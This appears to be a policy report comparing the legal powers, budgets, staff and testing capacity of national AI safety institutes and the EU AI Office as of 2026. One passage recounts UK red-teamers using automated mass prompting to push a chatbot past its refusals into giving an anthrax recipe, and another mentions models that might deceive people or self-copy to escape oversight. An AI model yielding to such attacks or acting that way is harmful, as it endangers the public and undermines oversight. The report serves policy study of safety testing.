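The powers to demand information come with duties to protect it. Article 78, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep business secrets, including source code, confidential. Outside experts who test models for the Commission must also commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols. Members of the scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

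Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange some confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of other countries if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The UK institute and the US center are not regulators, so a strict reading would exclude both even if they signed such an arrangement. The network's founding texts do not amount to one.

The Office has the strongest claim to information of any member but the least freedom to share it. It can still describe its test methods, discuss models that anyone can download, and share general lessons that don't reveal company secrets. The restriction applies to material that only the Office can compel companies to provide, such as internal risk assessments and results obtained with access to model weights.

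Information shared with the Office raises a different problem. Suppose the UK institute tests a model under a voluntary agreement, finds a dangerous weakness and tells its partners in the network. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation stops the Commission from acting on this information. It could ask the company for its own results on the same weakness, or evaluate the model itself. The company would then face a case that began with a test it had volunteered for.

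The finding could also become evidence. If the Commission relied on it in its preliminary findings, the company would have the right under the regulation to see the document, with business secrets and other confidential material removed. The company's named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally see the full version, under a duty of secrecy. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document from them if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. Anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for proceedings automatically agrees to these conditions.

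An institute whose tests draw on secret information about real threats would find this hard to accept. It might prefer to describe a weakness in general terms and let the Office find it with its own tests. I think the Commission would usually prefer that too, because a fine based on its own test, with full access and a documented method, would stand up better in court than one based on another government's report.

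The rules for outside experts may also make cooperation harder. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must take into account any contract they have had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. It is uncertain whether the UK institute's voluntary agreements qualify as contracts. If they do, the agreements that give the institute its access would count against its staff when the Commission chooses experts.

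### Does compulsion cost the EU goodwill?

A company has reasons to be more careful with a regulator than with a purely voluntary tester. An incomplete answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, so lawyers will check every sentence. Documents that a company shares informally can end up in a case file. A developer that finds a worrying flaw may therefore prefer to discuss it with the UK institute, which cannot punish it for its answers. It might also ask the institute not to tell the network, which would leave the other members unaware of the flaw.

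There is little evidence that this has happened. Mätzler noticed a change after August, but in the Office's manner rather than the companies'. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents, which it judged insufficient. That might reflect the companies' caution or just an incomplete first draft. Nobody has compared what companies told the Office before and after 2 August.

In an earlier case that points the other way, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model before the powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It did so even though the law already set the date from which access could become compulsory. A company may well be more willing to give access to a regulator that will soon be able to require it.

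The 17 days in September 2026 when the White House cut the UK institute off from new American models give defenders of legal power a strong argument. If the Commission had demanded access to a model on the EU market under Article 92, the developer would have had to weigh the White House's request against a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. It might still have refused, or taken the model off the European market. Before the change in August, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

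The strength of this argument depends on whether the Commission uses its powers. In November a group of civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs more capacity to check those declarations. The Office's safety unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

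The Office's legal power looks more useful to the EU than to the network. It lets the EU demand information about released models without relying on the goodwill of the company or the US government. But the other members cannot see most of what the Office obtains, and the Office cannot promise them that a shared finding will not be used in an enforcement case. The network would benefit mainly if companies that fixed a flaw for the European market released the same fix everywhere.

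The Commission may also cooperate through other forums. Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing global rules for such incidents through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Governments can negotiate commitments in those forums, which the network was not designed for.

### The EU and France

Because France is represented in the network twice, its partners need to know which representative is responsible for what, and the AI Act partly settles this. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and delegates that work to the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains. France cannot demand Anthropic's risk assessment or fine OpenAI under those rules, and French officials cannot promise the network how the Commission will treat a model.

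France keeps control of its own research, and its institute can test models by agreement, as the British one does. France can also influence the Office from inside the EU, because the Office has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and France has a seat on the Board along with the other 26 member states.

The division between the French and EU seats is much less clear on subjects outside enforcement, such as a common method for testing agents. The network's founding texts do not assign subjects to either seat. France and the EU could in principle take different positions on the same technical question. A foreign institute has to ask the Commission what European law requires, but it can approach either the Commission or France about joint research. France may be the easier partner for an institute with sensitive results, because it has no power to fine the developer under the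 Act's rules on general-purpose models. However, France is an EU member, so the Commission could ask it what it knows.

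## What are the institutes in Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, Australia and Kenya for?

These governments wanted different things from their institutes. Korea's tests models, Japan's mostly writes guidance and coordinates ministries, and Canada's mostly pays for research. Kenya joined the network without an institute. None of the seven members has an institute that can fine a developer or order it to hand over a model. Only Korea's institute has a basis in statute, and its parent ministry holds some of the compulsory powers that the institute lacks.

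### Japan's coordinating office

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened on 14 February 2024. The government placed it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that already worked on software and cybersecurity, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The institute traces its origin to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led in 2023 and in which governments agreed on common principles for advanced AI.

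No statute created J-AISI. The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy for 2024 made it the central institution for AI safety in Japan (J-AISI, 2026). The government rewrites that strategy every year, so the designation is easy to change. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes AI rather than policing it and has no penalties that an institute could enforce.

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in J-AISI, including the Ministry of Defense, the National Police Agency, and the ministries for health, farming and transport. Five related organisations also take part. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses the institute's projects. The secretariat is in the IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Akiko Murakami has directed the institute since 2024 while holding senior data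 posts at Sompo, an insurance group.

This arrangement is attractive to foreign institutes because one office can speak to twelve parts of the Japanese government. But it probably slows J-AISI down on anything sensitive. An agreement to share secret test results, for example, would concern the defence, police and cybersecurity members as well as the economy ministry.

J-AISI's official role is to support public bodies and companies in making AI safe. It studies evaluation methods and helps create standards for the government, gathers the latest work from industry and universities, and works with foreign institutes towards an international consensus. J-AISI (2025) stated that it "is not an R&D organization", but the 2026 overview omits this statement and shows an "Evaluation & Research Team" in the secretariat. The change seems limited, since J-AISI still relies on a partnership agreement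 with four national research bodies, including RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics, for joint research.

J-AISI mainly publishes manuals. They include guides to what an evaluation should cover, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and data quality, a guidebook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer, and an "approach book" on responding to AI incidents. J-AISI also publishes a yearly report on AI safety in Japan. Its working group on evaluation, whose members come mostly from private companies, has subgroups on healthcare, robotics and data quality.

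Most of these readers are companies that build AI into products, not the few that train frontier models. The July 2026 overview lists no evaluation of a named model, which makes J-AISI sharply different from the UK institute, although both were labelled "first wave" in 2024. J-AISI can offer the network methods and vocabulary. It wrote one of its discussion papers, an "activity map" of AI safety, partly as a foundation for international cooperation. A partner that wants a second opinion on whether a new model can help attackers would have to go to J-AISI's research partners or elsewhere.

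In its status report for 2024, J-AISI said that governments were all investing reasonable amounts but building their institutes in different ways, which made coordination "even more difficult". It saw its own place inside a government agency as an advantage because it could promote policy on behalf of the country. These are a participant's judgements from the network's first months, not findings about a particular project that failed.

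### Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the law that now supports it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that this order was unusual. The law, known as the AI Basic Act or AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute is attached to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT.

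Article 12 provides for the institute. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists its tasks as analysing risks, developing standards and technology for safety evaluation, and cooperating internationally. The legislature left much of the detail to the government. In November 2025 the ministry opened consultation on a draft decree covering how the institute is designated and run, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. Because it is set up by law, the Korean institute is harder to abolish than the British or American one, but ministers can still reshape much of its work by decree.

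The act gives the enforcement powers to the ministry, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. Suppose an American company offers Korean users a system trained with more computing power than the government's threshold. The act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, so the company must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks and submit its findings to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect the company's premises, examine its records and compel it to supply data. It can then order the company to correct the problem. If the company ignores the order, it faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000.

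That ceiling would be negligible for a frontier developer. Korea's power over documents is more useful, but as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, it covers only data and records, and none of the steps obliges the company to let the institute test its model.

The institute is also less separate from the ministry than it appears. Its tasks include policy support for the government, and a foreign partner that sends it a worrying finding is sending it to a body affiliated with the ministry. The ministry could then question the developer, as the EU AI Office could, although the company would have much less to fear from a $21,000 fine than from an EU one.

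ITIF wanted the legislature to do more on testing and less on regulation. It would scrap the computing threshold, which it considers a poor guide to risk, and amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate systems already in use, monitor their failures and publish its findings. The proposal has merit, since an institute that tests products in hospitals or banks would learn things it could not learn from laboratory tests. But the computing threshold covers powerful models before anyone has recorded a failure, and testing after deployment would not replace that.

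The institute has been testing models without such an amendment. Its *AI Safety Assessment* page gives two examples of risks that need national attention: models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had evaluated between January 2025 and April 2026. 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, a ZDNet Korea article, that the list named the models and the kinds of test but gave no results.

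The first detailed report followed on 15 June and covered tests of AI agents that the institute had run with Singapore's institute. It identified the models only as A, B and C. Before that, the main exception to the institute's silence was an evaluation of Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao, which it did with the country's telecommunications standards association.

People in the industry told 이 that the reason for the secrecy is a science ministry project to build Korean foundation models, because published scores would show how far these trail the American ones. Nobody at the institute has confirmed this, but the institute has a conflict of interest either way, because its host ministry promotes some of the models it tests. The institute also has to help Korean firms. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* makes supporting them one of its three main aims, and its *AI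 Safety Policy* page offers them consulting on international evaluations and on complying with foreign rules. A Korean company might reasonably hope for a gentler report than a foreign rival would get.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, promised in June to publish nearly everything from then on unless the company being tested refuses. Such vetoes are common among bodies that test models only with the company's consent. Kim also said some models might stay anonymous at a company's request. If the institute passes results to the network on the same terms, partners will sometimes learn that a model failed without learning which one.

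The institute gained better connections with developers in 2026. The ministry signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on 17 June. According to 이, the agreements cover shared methods, tests in Korean, red teaming of agents and exchange of information about cyber threats. 이 does not mention any promise of the pre-release access that the UK institute has sought.

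In an interview reported in September in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Director Kim rated the UK as the leader in frontier evaluation and said that Korea had spent two years trying to catch up. Kim also hoped that Korea might one day evaluate American and Chinese models as a neutral third country, but called this a wish and said Korea would first need the skills to do it.

### Singapore's university centre

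Singapore's government made an existing university research centre its AI safety institute. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre was already researching "trust technologies". Its notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024), dates the decision to 22 May 2024, the day after leaders signed the Seoul Statement. IMDA is a statutory board, a public agency with its own legal existence, which both promotes the digital economy and regulates parts of it.

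The task of Singapore's institute is to fill gaps in the science of AI safety. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists four initial areas: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance, and governance. The institute is also meant to bring Singapore's researchers together and give the government scientific advice. None of these tasks involves supervising companies, so the institute can publish research on a dangerous model, but another part of the government would have to decide whether to restrict it.

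IMDA runs the better-known testing programme, AI Verify, which its page *About Trust Technologies* describes alongside the AI safety institute. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use on their own AI systems. This reverses the British arrangement, because the state supplies the tools and the company does the testing.

In October 2026 IMDA extended this approach to AI agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) describes a starter kit that checks which tools an agent used, which data it accessed and what it decided. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI.

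This kind of accreditation is close to what Cavanaugh and Camilleri had urged Britain to adopt. It could matter more to the network than another set of guidelines, because if other members agreed to recognise a Singaporean accreditation, a developer could have one firm test its product for several markets.

Singapore has also sought a connection with a frontier developer, signing an agreement with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). The agreement covers the exchange of good practice and governance frameworks. The word "explore" is cautious, and the two sides can exchange practices without Singapore's testers getting access to an unreleased model.

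Singapore's partners therefore have two organisations to contact. The university centre is the obvious one for a joint paper or a new test method. Questions about standards for companies, or about what the government would do with a result, go to IMDA.

### Canada's grants and France's grouping

Canada launched its institute in November 2024, shortly before the network's first meeting. It belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, and is based on a government decision and a budget rather than a statute. The government's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the institute had no general AI law to help enforce. Its abbreviation is CAISI, which the US center formerly used too, so some documents from 2025 and 2026 are easy to misread.

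Canada's institute has two streams of work. CIFAR, a research charity, gives grants to independent researchers, mostly in universities, and awarded its first in 2025. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses.

The two streams suit different kinds of cooperation. Grants are good for questions that may take years, such as how to make a model's goals reliable, and a professor with a grant can work with colleagues in London or Tokyo without diplomatic approval. Grants are of little use when a developer offers a model for testing ten days before its release, because an academic funded for one project cannot be told to drop it and may lack clearance to see secret information about threats. Only the government stream, the part of the institute that resembles the UK's, could take part in such tests.

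France announced its institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The institute, INESIA, is a grouping of four existing organisations:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing;
- PEReN, a government unit of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

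Two offices steer the group: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The government did not create a new legal entity, and each organisation in the group keeps its own staff, budget and legal powers.

INESIA's founding announcement gave it three jobs: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the application of AI regulation, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. The second job weakens the advantage France might otherwise have as a partner for institutes that worry about the EU AI Office, because some of INESIA's staff are supposed to help regulators. A British tester with a sensitive result would want to know which of INESIA's four organisations would read it.

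INESIA gives France more practical ability than its lack of a headquarters suggests. LNE was evaluating AI systems before INESIA existed, and ANSSI has long experience of attacks on computer networks. INESIA adds a common programme, but it has no obvious way to compel any of its four members except through the two offices that steer it.

### Australia's late start and Kenya's seat

Australia was a founding member of the network but had no institute of its own during its first year. The government announced one on 25 November 2025, placing it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and planned for it to start work in early 2026.

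The Australian institute's announced tasks are to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns about their risks and harms, and advise ministers and regulators. A week after announcing the institute, the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws, though it had earlier considered mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. The institute therefore advises separate regulators for consumers, privacy or medicines, each with its own statute. If it found that a chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, it could inform the medicines regulator, which would have to decide whether its law covered the product.

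This might work well for harms that an existing regulator recognises. It fits frontier models less well, because no Australian regulator has the general job of deciding whether they are safe to release. Even if it opened on the government's timetable, the institute had been working for less than a year by late 2026, so its announced mandate is a better guide to its purpose than its record.

When the network began, Kenya had no AI safety institute. The government held its seat, and the ministry responsible for communications and the digital economy was the natural home for the subject. The network describes its members broadly enough to allow this. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but that is different from having a body that tests models. It is hard to tell whether Kenya has started such a body since then, because lists of the network's members, including the one in J-AISI's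 July 2026 overview, name countries and not the bodies that represent them.

Kenya has a seat in the network but no institute. It is the only African member, and its officials can tell the others how models perform in languages and conditions that researchers in London would not think to test. But Kenya has no technical staff to commit, so if the network asks each member to repeat an experiment, it needs a university, a company or another institute to do the work.

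### Sorting the seven

The types below describe what each member is mainly for, and the legal footing shows how easily its government could change that.

| Member | Start | Host | Legal footing | Main type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, under the economy ministry and Digital Agency | Government strategy | Guideline writer and coordinator |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Designation by IMDA | Research centre, with tools from IMDA |
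| Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, under the science ministry | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Tester |
| Canada | November 2024 | ISED | Government decision | Research funder |
| France | January 2025 | Four existing bodies, steered by two offices | Government decision, no new legal entity | Coordinator |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Tester and adviser, as planned |
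| Kenya | No institute on joining | Government | None for an institute | Diplomatic seat |

Singapore is the hardest of these countries to classify. Its institute does research, its regulator writes testing tools such as AI Verify, and the companies using those tools do much of the testing. Calling Singapore a tester is fair for its joint work with Korea but misleading for AI Verify.

France's institute is formally a coordinator, but the organisations it coordinates can test models themselves. Japan's institute coordinates mostly among ministries and relies on its partners for research capacity. A network that treated the two as equivalent would wrongly ask Japan for experiments and France for guidebooks.

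Of the seven institutes, Korea's is the most clearly focused on testing, but it also advises the companies it tests and works under a ministry that can investigate them. If the ministry began asking the institute for evidence against developers, Korea would move closer to the EU's position, and companies that now cooperate freely might reconsider what they send.

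## How large are the gaps in money, staff and technical skill?

The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest known budget in the network, at £66 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff. Both figures are from its website in June 2026. Most leading developers are based in the US, where Congress gave the national center $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Canada and Australia have announced multi-year funding that probably comes to less than that per year. Reliable figures for the institutes in Japan, Korea, Singapore and France are hard to find, so a full ranking would be guesswork.

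### Making the sums comparable

Governments often announce the total they will spend over several years, and comparing that total with another country's yearly budget can greatly exaggerate a gap. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star in May 2026, set £360 million ($480 million) of British government backing beside the roughly $10 million that the US center would receive that year. By those figures, the UK institute has 48 times as much money. But £360 million would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year, so it almost certainly covers several years. At the article's exchange rate, £66 million is $88 million, which makes the gap for a single year nearly nine to one.

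The Associated Press, in a November story carried by ABC News, similarly put the center's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer had found a smaller gap, almost six to one, because it counted $15 million for the US center. That figure included half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. This is probably the same $10 million from the fund that the General Services Administration announced for the center's predecessor in July 2024 (GSA (2024)). When the loan runs out, the gap will widen again unless Congress provides more money. The regular appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and the House bill to put the center into law would only double it.

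In 2024 the Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. New bodies rarely spend evenly because they have few people to pay at first, so actual spending in 2026 could be well above or below that average.

Australia's annual budget is harder to estimate. hey.paris, a personal blog on AI policy, reports a commitment of A$29.9 million from November 2025 but doesn't give the period it covers. Over four years, the period Australian budgets normally use, that would be about A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$15 million a year over two.

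The British figure may soon be out of date too. On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), again without saying over how many years. If all of this is added to the £66 million, the yearly budget would rise by about a third if the money is spread over five years and nearly double if it is spread over two.

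Where funding is listed as "not known" in the table, it may be included in the accounts of a larger host organisation. The government is not necessarily keeping the figure secret.

| Member | Annual budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 | More than 100 | June 2026, AI Security Institute |
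| United States | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of the UK's | Not known | July 2026, FedScoop and Transformer |
| European Union | Not known | About 140 in the whole AI Office | 36 in the evaluation unit | 2026, Pisonero Hernández (Office); July 2026, Stan (unit) |
| Canada | C$10 million on average | Not known | Not known | 2024, government announcement |
| Australia | About A$7.5 million, if the money covers four years | Not known | Not known | November 2025, hey.paris |
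| Japan | Not known | Not known | Not known | Secretariat inside the IPA |
| Korea | Not known | Not known | Not known | Institute inside ETRI |
| Singapore | Not known | Not known | Not known | Centre inside Nanyang Technological University |
| France | Not known | Not known | Not known | Staff belong to four organisations |
| Kenya | Not known | Not known | Not known | No institute when it joined |

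Sources differ on the size of the UK institute's staff. The Star's article gives "roughly 100 employees", but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff and lists separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The total must therefore be higher than 100, though the institute's website does not give it. Transformer estimates that the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff, which suggests that the center employs a few dozen people.

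### Resources outside the budget

Computing time is the largest item missing from the table. The UK institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, spread across the AI Research Resource and a programme to build an exascale supercomputer (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second). One of the new machines, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT). Other researchers also use these machines, so the £1.5 billion should not be added to the institute's budget. But an institute in a country without such a programme would have to buy computing time at commercial prices.

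Companies can also cover part of the cost. HM Treasury's October package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The full amount would be twice the government's funding for the lab and about three times the UK institute's yearly budget, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

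Some institutes also rely on people paid by other organisations. The US center's acting head is also the director of NIST, and one of its teams takes on researchers through a National Academies fellowship programme. France's institute is staffed entirely by its four member organisations, so a low budget for the institute itself would be a poor measure of what France can do.

Reorganisations make it harder to compare figures from one year to the next. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the UK institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its spending will presumably appear in different accounts after the move.

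### The EU's 36 evaluators

The exact workload of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit is unclear because Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the first requests for information.

If a dozen companies sell models with systemic risk, the unit would have three people for each, and fewer once some staff worked on general methods or on the larger number of companies with lighter duties. The UK institute has about three times as many technical staff and can choose which models to test. The EU's evaluators also have to produce findings that would survive a challenge in court, which takes time that testers in a voluntary scheme can spend on other models. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic at once, the two cases could occupy much of the unit.

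Outside experts could ease the shortage of testers, but the Office's own staff would still have to choose them, check their independence and judge their work.

### Signs of technical skill

The US center shows that an institute's technical skill need not match its funding. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the center has six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. It nominally covers much the same areas as the UK institute, with far fewer staff.

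The US center has far fewer public results than the UK institute. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is decent evidence that their output differs, but it covers only what the developers chose to publish. The US center may have reported flaws privately, or spent its time measuring what the models could do. Since June 2026 it has also had orders not to publish its assessments of the models it reviews.

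Whether testers can break a model's safeguards depends heavily on their tools and experience. The Star reports that four of the UK institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe with a list of equipment. The same red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. A less skilled team might have given up after the first refusals and reported that the safeguards worked.

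Counts of evaluations are a poor measure of technical skill. The UK institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT. Korea's institute listed 42 in 16 months, yet its director rates the UK ahead. An "evaluation" may be anything from a single run of a standard set of questions to weeks of work by specialists. The UK institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so its published work understates what it can do.

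Inspect, the software for running evaluations that the UK institute released in May 2024, is a better sign of capacity. Anyone can use and modify it for free. A test written in Inspect combines a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them, and a method for scoring the results. Another institute can run the same test on a different model, or change one part and keep the others. According to hey.paris, Inspect includes more than 100 ready-made evaluations, along with tools for monitoring tests and displaying results.

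Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. DSIT calls Inspect an "international reference point". The department is praising its own institute, but the wide adoption supports the claim. Writing and maintaining software that other governments rely on requires engineers as well as experts on weapons or hacking, and few of the smaller institutes could spare the engineers. Inspect also makes joint testing easier, because partners can start from the same code.

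Inspect reduces the skill needed to run an existing test. It doesn't help much with deciding what to test next, or with judging whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. An institute that only runs other people's tests will find it harder to notice a danger that nobody has written a test for.

### Pay, recruitment and departures

Public institutes cannot match what companies pay. Staff at the UK institute, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The Star, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Congress gives the US center $10 million a year, which is what a company would spend on five researchers paid $2 million each.

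A small institute could not afford many people even at British salaries. If all of the UK institute's 100 or so technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total about £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its budget. That would leave money for other staff, computing, outside specialists and grants. At the same salary, 51 people would use up the US center's entire appropriation, leaving nothing for tests.

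The UK institute has nevertheless recruited well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. Some recruits describe the job as a "tour of duty", a few years of public service between private jobs. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, used the same phrase at a House hearing in July 2026, saying the US center needed more money to attract people for such tours. He acknowledged that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer, had made a similar point about federal AI work, according to Lawfare.

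The American center further narrows its pool of candidates by hiring only US citizens, whereas the head of the UK institute's red team, Xander Davies, is an American who chose London over a technology job in San Francisco. At the end of September 2026, all six of the center's teams said they were not hiring. A small budget would explain this, although the center's move towards the White House may also have played a part.

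Staff losses have hit the US center harder than low pay alone would suggest. In February 2025 the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The center was especially exposed because the cuts targeted probationary employees across the government, and most of its staff were still on probation because it was new (Axios, 2025). It survived, despite Fortune's (2025) judgment that it was "effectively done for", and was signing new agreements with developers a year later, though it is not clear how many people it lost. By November 2026 the Associated Press was reporting further departures, in addition to the two directors who left that year.

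The UK institute, like its American counterpart, had uncertain leadership in mid-2026. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had held the post since September 2025. But the institute kept its chief technology officer, chief scientist and research director, whose experience at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford would be harder to replace.

### What one evaluation costs

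The computing for a single attempt at a hacking task is fairly cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With that limit, it found that an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000.

Costs rise quickly when testers want to know the most a model can do. The institute found that each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by roughly the same amount. After three doublings, each run can use eight times as many tokens, so the set of tasks could cost up to $80,000.

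Cheaper tests miss some of what models can do. A later AI Security Institute study found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite only when given at least 10 million tokens. Some tasks needed as many as 50 million, and the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. An institute that stopped at one million tokens to save money would underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. The UK institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

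Staff cost more than computing. If ten specialists at the top of the British pay scale took one model through all three tiers of the UK institute's testing in eight weeks, their salaries would come to about £220,000 (nearly $300,000), around thirty times the cost of the basic computing. The team size is an assumption, and a test in a new subject would also need time for writing the tasks.

A test that takes ten people two months would occupy less than a tenth of the UK institute's technical staff, so others could test a second model or study safeguards at the same time. An institute with only ten technical staff would have to stop all other work for those two months. If another developer released a model in the third week, the institute would have to ignore it or cut the first test short.

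Such an institute would also struggle to build its own hard tests. The UK institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. Staff have to build the network, check that a person can complete the attack, and fix any unintended shortcuts that models find. Assessing biological weapons risks requires different specialists, often with security clearance. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices also need participants and laboratories.

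Australia will face this problem early. It opened its institute in 2026, according to The Star. The institute's job advertisements listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, information integrity and wider systemic risks. Its A$29.9 million is probably not enough to cover them all, according to hey.paris. On A$7.5 million a year, it could probably do serious original work on one or two. For the others, it would have to run tests that someone else wrote or rely on results from a partner with access to the model.

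## Who decides which institutes may test an unreleased model?

The company that built the model decides, but the government of its home country can press it to decide differently. The US government did so twice in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had reviewed them. British testers regained access by mid-October, after the US government changed its mind.

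### The company's choice and the government's pressure

An unreleased model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and outsiders can reach it only through a connection the developer sets up. The developer therefore chooses which institutes to invite, which version they see, how long they can test it and whether they may study anything beyond the model's replies. The developer's voluntary agreements describe what it intends to do, and it can treat the next model differently.

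A government cannot get its institute access to closed models just by giving it a wider task. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, a British minister wrote in 2025 that they had told the UK institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute can download an open-weight model and test it, but it needs the developer's consent to test a closed one.

The developer's home government can ask the company to wait, or it can issue a legal order, for example under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners.

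A home government's request to review a model first can shut out a foreign institute without anyone formally refusing it access. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and has promised a foreign institute the final two weeks for testing. The developer's home government asks to go first and finishes the day before the release. The institute then cannot run its test, even though the developer was willing to allow it.

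An institute in this position has few options. The network has no complaints procedure, and the institute cannot enforce a voluntary agreement in court. Its ministers can lobby the other government, and its staff can test the model after release, if the developer releases it. Only the EU AI Office has a legal claim to access, and that claim is firm only for models on the European market.

### How Washington began to approve users

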